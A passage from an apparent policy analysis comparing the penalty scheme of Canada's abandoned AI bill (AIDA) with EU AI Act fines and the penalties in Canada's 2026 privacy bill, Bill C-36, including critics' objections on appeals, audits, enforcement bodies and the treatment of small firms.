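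He proposed bringing AIDA's fines into line with the consumer product law. A $5 million limit would have cut the section 30 maximum from $10 million to $5 million for a company with $40 million in revenue, and from $30 million to $5 million for a company with $1 billion. The change was meant partly to protect small companies, but the largest would have gained most. Applying the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage, as the EU AI Act does for small firms, would have been a better way to help start-ups.

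The government chose a weaker protection. Its 2023 amendments required the commissioner to consider the nature and size of a company's business when enforcing the act. Companies would also have had to take their own size into account when writing an accountability framework, so a ten-person firm could have kept simpler policies than a bank. Neither change limited what a court could impose, so a small company would have had to rely on the commissioner, a prosecutor or a judge to show restraint.

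### Appeals, audits and overlapping fines

Sookman also wanted companies to have a right to appeal the minister's orders on questions of law or of mixed law and fact. Without one, a company would have had to ask the Federal Court for judicial review. The bar association noted that judges in such cases usually ask whether the decision was reasonable, which is easier for the government to show than that it was correct. The November package did not add an appeal. This was a serious gap, because an order to stop running a system could have cost a company more than a fine would.

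The amendments strengthened one business objection. The new audit powers made the commissioner less dependent on companies, but also let the commissioner enter their computer systems remotely. The Chamber feared for trade secrets and users' data, and warned that other governments might copy the power for worse purposes. The text allowed remote entry to a non-public place only with the knowledge of its owner or the person in charge, and only for as long as the audit required. However, it did not require their consent, and the amendments did not grant the Chamber's request to exclude source code and user data.

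Finally, Sookman objected to what he called "double jeopardy". A company that mishandled anonymized data might have faced fines under both AIDA and the new privacy act, with maximums of 3% and 5% of global revenue respectively. Section 29's ban on combining a penalty with a prosecution did not cover proceedings under another act. The 2023 amendments removed the clearest overlap by dropping AIDA's separate duty on anonymized data. A company that knowingly used illegally obtained personal information to build an AI system could still have broken both acts.

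### Where the critics agreed and where they parted

Both sides wanted the regulator to be independent of the industry department, and wanted Parliament to set more of the rules itself. The Chamber and the bar association asked for an independent regulator in almost the same terms as the civil-liberties groups.

Sookman wanted lower maximum fines, while the amendments that Balsillie and colleagues proposed dealt with consultation, human rights and oversight, and left the amounts alone. Sookman also praised a British private member's bill under which Parliament would have to approve AI regulations before they took effect, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law 'fundamentally flawed,' Parliament told*. The same approach in Canada would have let MPs see the penalties without fixing every amount in the act. But putting a maximum in the act would have been simpler, and companies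 would have known from the start the largest penalty they could face.

Critics split less predictably over who should impose penalties. Sookman wanted an independent tribunal, and the bar association wanted to use the one in Bill C-27's privacy reforms. Tessono and colleagues, who wanted stronger enforcement, were also open to a tribunal or to having the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties. But Yuka Sai, a committee witness who criticized AIDA for lacking independent oversight, called the privacy tribunal "purpose-built to kill enforcement" of the new privacy act. Sai thought it would delay cases and come under industry's influence, and wanted the Privacy Commissioner to impose penalties, with an appeal to the Federal Court, according to openparliament.ca.

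The Competition Bureau might have been a model for a compromise. Tessono and colleagues admired its independence, and the Chamber wanted the AI commissioner's powers to resemble the bureau's. The competition commissioner investigates cases, and a separate tribunal can order a penalty. Sai, however, cited the Competition Tribunal as an example of what to avoid. It would have been sensible for an independent AI commissioner to impose small penalties for simple breaches, such as a missing web page, and for a tribunal to decide cases that could cost a company a share of its revenue. The larger penalties would also have been the most open to a Charter challenge.

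The critics disagreed most about whether ordinary breaches should be crimes. Sookman wanted prosecutors to prove that an offender had acted knowingly, and the Chamber wanted criminal liability only for the worst conduct. Another witness saw a tension in AIDA's design between the need to apply criminal penalties only at a high threshold and the need to reduce as many harms from AI as possible (testimony at openparliament.ca).

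Administrative penalties could have eased that tension, but section 29 did not create any. If Parliament had removed the section 30 offences and changed nothing else, a company could have neglected its ordinary duties without risking a fine or penalty until the cabinet made regulations. To meet the business objection without weakening enforcement, Parliament would have needed to create an administrative penalty in the statute itself, with a maximum and a body to impose it, as the privacy act in the same bill did.

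## How the penalties compare with the EU AI Act and Canada's 2026 privacy bill

AIDA's text included no maximum administrative penalty. The European Union set maximums in its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Canadian government included one in Bill C-36, the privacy bill it tabled on 15 June 2026. Administrative penalties under the EU act are called "fines", although authorities can impose them without a criminal trial.

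| | AIDA: administrative penalties | AIDA: section 30 fines | EU AI Act: fines | Bill C-36: administrative penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the maximum is written | Left to regulations | In the bill | In the act | In the bill |
| Highest maximum | None set | $10 million or 3% of revenue | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $10 million or 3% of revenue |
| Who imposes it | Left to regulations | A criminal court | National authorities or the European Commission | A new Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner |
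| Criminal conviction needed | No | Yes | No | No |
| Small firms | Left to regulations | Same formula as large firms | Usually a lower maximum | Same formula as large firms |
| In force | Never | Never | Partly | No |

The maximum is the greater of the fixed sum and the percentage, except where the EU's rule for small firms applies.

### How the EU sets its fines

Article 99 of the EU act, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII* reproduces, has three levels:

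- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for using AI in a way that the act prohibits, such as social scoring
- €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, including those on high-risk systems
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

A small or medium-sized firm faces the lower of the two amounts. To qualify, it must have fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million.

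A separate provision, Article 101, allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, if they broke the rules intentionally or negligently. This article has no lower maximum for small firms.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the "digital omnibus" package, amended the EU AI Act from 27 July 2026. It kept the amounts but gave more companies the lower maximum. "Small mid-caps", which the trade group ACT (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover, now get the lower maximum at the 3% and 1% levels. A company with 600 employees and €140 million in turnover used to face a maximum of €15 million for breaching a high-risk duty, and now faces €4.2 million. Its maximum for a prohibited practice is still €35 million.

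The omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the act. The office is now responsible for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and it can itself impose the Article 99 fines on their providers. For example, it supervises hiring software that a model developer builds on its own model, while a national authority normally supervises similar software that a start-up builds on another company's model.

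Within this area, the AI Office can fine a company for ignoring an order. AIDA did not clearly make that an offence. The office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. For a company with €1 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about €137,000 a day. The office must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

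The European Commission promotes the AI industry as well as policing it, a weakness that AIDA's critics would recognize. But the court's power to replace the amount of a penalty is a stronger check than anything section 29 of AIDA guaranteed. Article 85 of the EU act, which appears in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, also lets anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the rules complain to the authority. That includes a rejected job applicant, who had no such right under AIDA.

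### The maximums for three companies

The table applies the rules to companies with turnover of €40 million, €1 billion and €400 billion, on the assumption that the first counts as a small firm. The last row gives AIDA's section 30 maximum for companies with the same revenue in Canadian dollars.

| Rule | 40 million | 1 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: prohibited practices | €2.8 million | €70 million | €28 billion |
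| EU: most other duties | €1.2 million | €30 million | €12 billion |
| EU: misleading information | €400,000 | €10 million | €4 billion |
| EU: general-purpose models | €15 million | €30 million | €12 billion |
| AIDA: section 30 | $10 million | $30 million | $12 billion |

In local currency, AIDA's maximum equals the EU's 3% level for the two larger companies. For the smallest company, AIDA's maximum is 25% of revenue, more than eight times the EU's 3%. If AIDA had used the lower amount for small firms, the maximum for that company would have been $1.2 million.

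The EU AI Act is harsher than AIDA on some companies below the largest. A company with revenue of 300 million would have faced a maximum of $10 million under section 30 of AIDA, but faces €15 million under the EU's 3% level because it is too large to qualify for the lower amount. A small provider of general-purpose models with €40 million in turnover could also owe €15 million under the EU Act, or 37.5% of its turnover.

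An EU authority could probably base the fine for a multinational's subsidiary on the revenue of the whole group, which AIDA did not clearly allow. This is because Article 99 of the EU act refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", a term that the omnibus uses for a group that can contain several providers.

### Why equal maximums do not deter equally

A company deciding whether to break a rule has reason to consider its chance of being punished as well as the size of the penalty. Suppose a company with revenue of $1 billion could save $2 million by not testing its hiring software, and would have to pay the full $30 million if the authorities succeeded against it. If the chance of paying were one in five, the expected cost would be $6 million, so testing would be cheaper. If the chance were one in fifty, the expected cost would be $600,000, and the company would expect to gain by breaking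 the rule. These odds are invented, but they show how the same maximum can deter one company and not another.

A criminal fine under AIDA would probably have been less likely than a fine under the EU AI Act, because AIDA required a prosecution and proof beyond reasonable doubt. An EU authority can investigate, decide and set the fine itself, and a company that disagrees has to challenge the decision.

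This difference may matter less than it appears. A conviction carries a stigma that an administrative fine does not, so some companies might fear even a small chance of conviction. Administrative enforcement can also be slow. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that splitting enforcement of the EU's data protection law among 27 national authorities has slowed it, and that critics have accused some authorities of applying the law inconsistently. The European Commission avoids that problem when it fines model providers directly, but national authorities still handle many Article 99 cases.

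### What the EU can enforce so far

The EU has brought its rules into force in stages. The original bans have applied since February 2025. Duties on general-purpose models followed in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to the Commission, the AI Office discussed compliance with providers during that year. The Canadian government had also planned a gentle start for AIDA, but had not fixed a date for penalties to begin.

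On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information from model providers, examine their models, require corrections and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Duties to tell people about certain uses of AI began the same day. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

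Most duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its two main stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were late. A company selling biased hiring software in the EU therefore cannot yet incur a fine for breaching the high-risk rules.

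The European Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under the AI Act by early December 2026. The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed. Campaigners and researchers were urging EU leaders to follow up such requests with every available measure, up to fines and removal from the market. Four months is a short time to complete a case, so the absence of a fine is weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will be.

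### Bill C-36's penalties

Bill C-36 would replace Canada's private-sector privacy rules with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. It keeps the amounts from the privacy act in Bill C-27. An administrative penalty could reach the greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenue. According to DLA Piper (2026), fines could reach the greater of $25 million and 5% of that revenue on indictment, or $20 million and 4% on summary conviction.

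The maximum penalty under Canada's 2026 privacy bill covers all the breaches found in one investigation, as Insurance Business' *New federal privacy bill imposes penalties and data duties on insurers* explains. If an investigator found five breaches at a company with $1 billion in revenue, the company could owe up to $30 million in total for all five. AIDA did not limit the total penalty for breaches found in one investigation.

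Law firms have described the enforcer in different ways. Gittens, Promislow and colleagues (2026), in *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, say that a new five-member Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would administer the penalties, while other summaries refer to a commissioner. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), the government's statement on the bill and the Charter, shows how the two fit together:

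1. One member of the new commission would serve as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. This commissioner would investigate and could issue a notice of contravention containing a penalty.
2. The company could ask the commission to review the notice. The commission could confirm, cancel or vary the decision, according to Blakes.
3. The company could appeal to the Federal Court.

The existing Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government, would therefore not impose penalties and would lose responsibility for private-sector privacy. The new process also leaves out the separate tribunal over which Bill C-27 had stalled. That should make penalties quicker, but the commissioner who imposes them would belong to the commission that reviews them, so the Federal Court would be the first fully separate body to review them.

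This has revived the argument about independence. In *Fix Bill C-36*, the digital-rights group OpenMedia objects that the cabinet would appoint the commission, which would report to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, whose job includes attracting investment in AI. Critics of AIDA had said much the same about the industry minister.

C-36 corrects several weaknesses in AIDA's penalty scheme. The bill sets the maximum penalty, lists criteria for deciding the amount and provides a route of appeal. The justice department could therefore cite a cap and statutory criteria in defending the scheme under the Charter, which it could not do for AIDA. The bill also answers part of the business objection to AIDA by separating ordinary breaches, which could bring an administrative penalty, from offences, most of which require the company to have acted knowingly. Disobeying an order that the commission made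 after a review would also be an offence.

Canada's 2026 privacy bill would still allow penalties that are large relative to a small firm's revenue. A company with $40 million in revenue could face a $10 million penalty, the same as the maximum under section 30 of AIDA, although the new commissioner could choose a much smaller sum.

Bill C-36 is not yet law. Solomon tabled it four days before MPs were due to leave for the summer, and the Parliament of Canada recorded no second-reading debate before the break. On 19 September, Rijo (2026) reported in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* that the fall session would decide whether the bill passes. Even if it does, the penalties would take effect only on a date chosen by the cabinet. The law professor Michael Geist expects that to be about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries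 the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). The new commission also depends on Bill C-34, a separate online safety bill that would create it under a different name.

### The decision not to revive AIDA

C-36 contains no replacement for AIDA. The government set out its alternative in *AI for All*, the national AI strategy that Prime Minister Mark Carney launched on 4 June 2026, eleven days before Solomon tabled the privacy bill. According to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, the strategy relies on privacy reform, online safety legislation and sector-specific measures instead of a single AI law.

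There is a reasonable case for this approach. A regulator that already supervises banks or medical devices understands the harm that AI could do there, and companies would not have to follow a second set of rules for the same product. privacylawyer.ca (2026), a Canadian privacy lawyer's blog, argues that AIDA "didn't belong in Bill C-27 in the first place", though that supports having a separate AI bill as much as having none.

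C-36 has some rules on AI. WeirFoulds explains that companies would have to describe their use of automated decision systems in their privacy policies. If a system made a prediction, recommendation or decision with "a legal or similarly significant effect" on someone, the company would have to provide an explanation. A job applicant rejected by hiring software could probably use this rule to find out why. Once the commissioner or the Federal Court had found that a company broke the act, anyone affected could also sue for damages.

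But an explanation comes after the decision, whereas AIDA would have required the company to look for bias and reduce it. An applicant who receives an explanation may not learn that the software ranks women below equally qualified men, because that pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants.

The privacy bill also applies only to personal information. If an AI system damaged factory equipment by misreading its sensors, the new commissioner would normally have no case to investigate. Bill C-34 would add rules for social media and AI chatbots, with an emphasis on children's safety, but it isn't a general AI law either. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association has criticized C-36 for not going far enough on documented AI harms, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026).

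The case for a separate law is strongest for general-purpose models. Developers sell them for use in almost every field, so no single sector's regulator is well placed to supervise them. AIDA's 2023 amendments would have regulated these developers, and the EU can now fine model providers that break its rules. Canadians may benefit if a provider makes the same improvements everywhere, but Canada would have no say in how the EU enforces those rules.

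The EU's delays give the Canadian government some support. The EU adopted a detailed AI law, then had to postpone much of it because standards and authorities were not ready. But it kept the maximum fines, so companies know what they could owe when the postponed duties begin. Canada could also set maximum fines in a new AI law and have the duties begin later.
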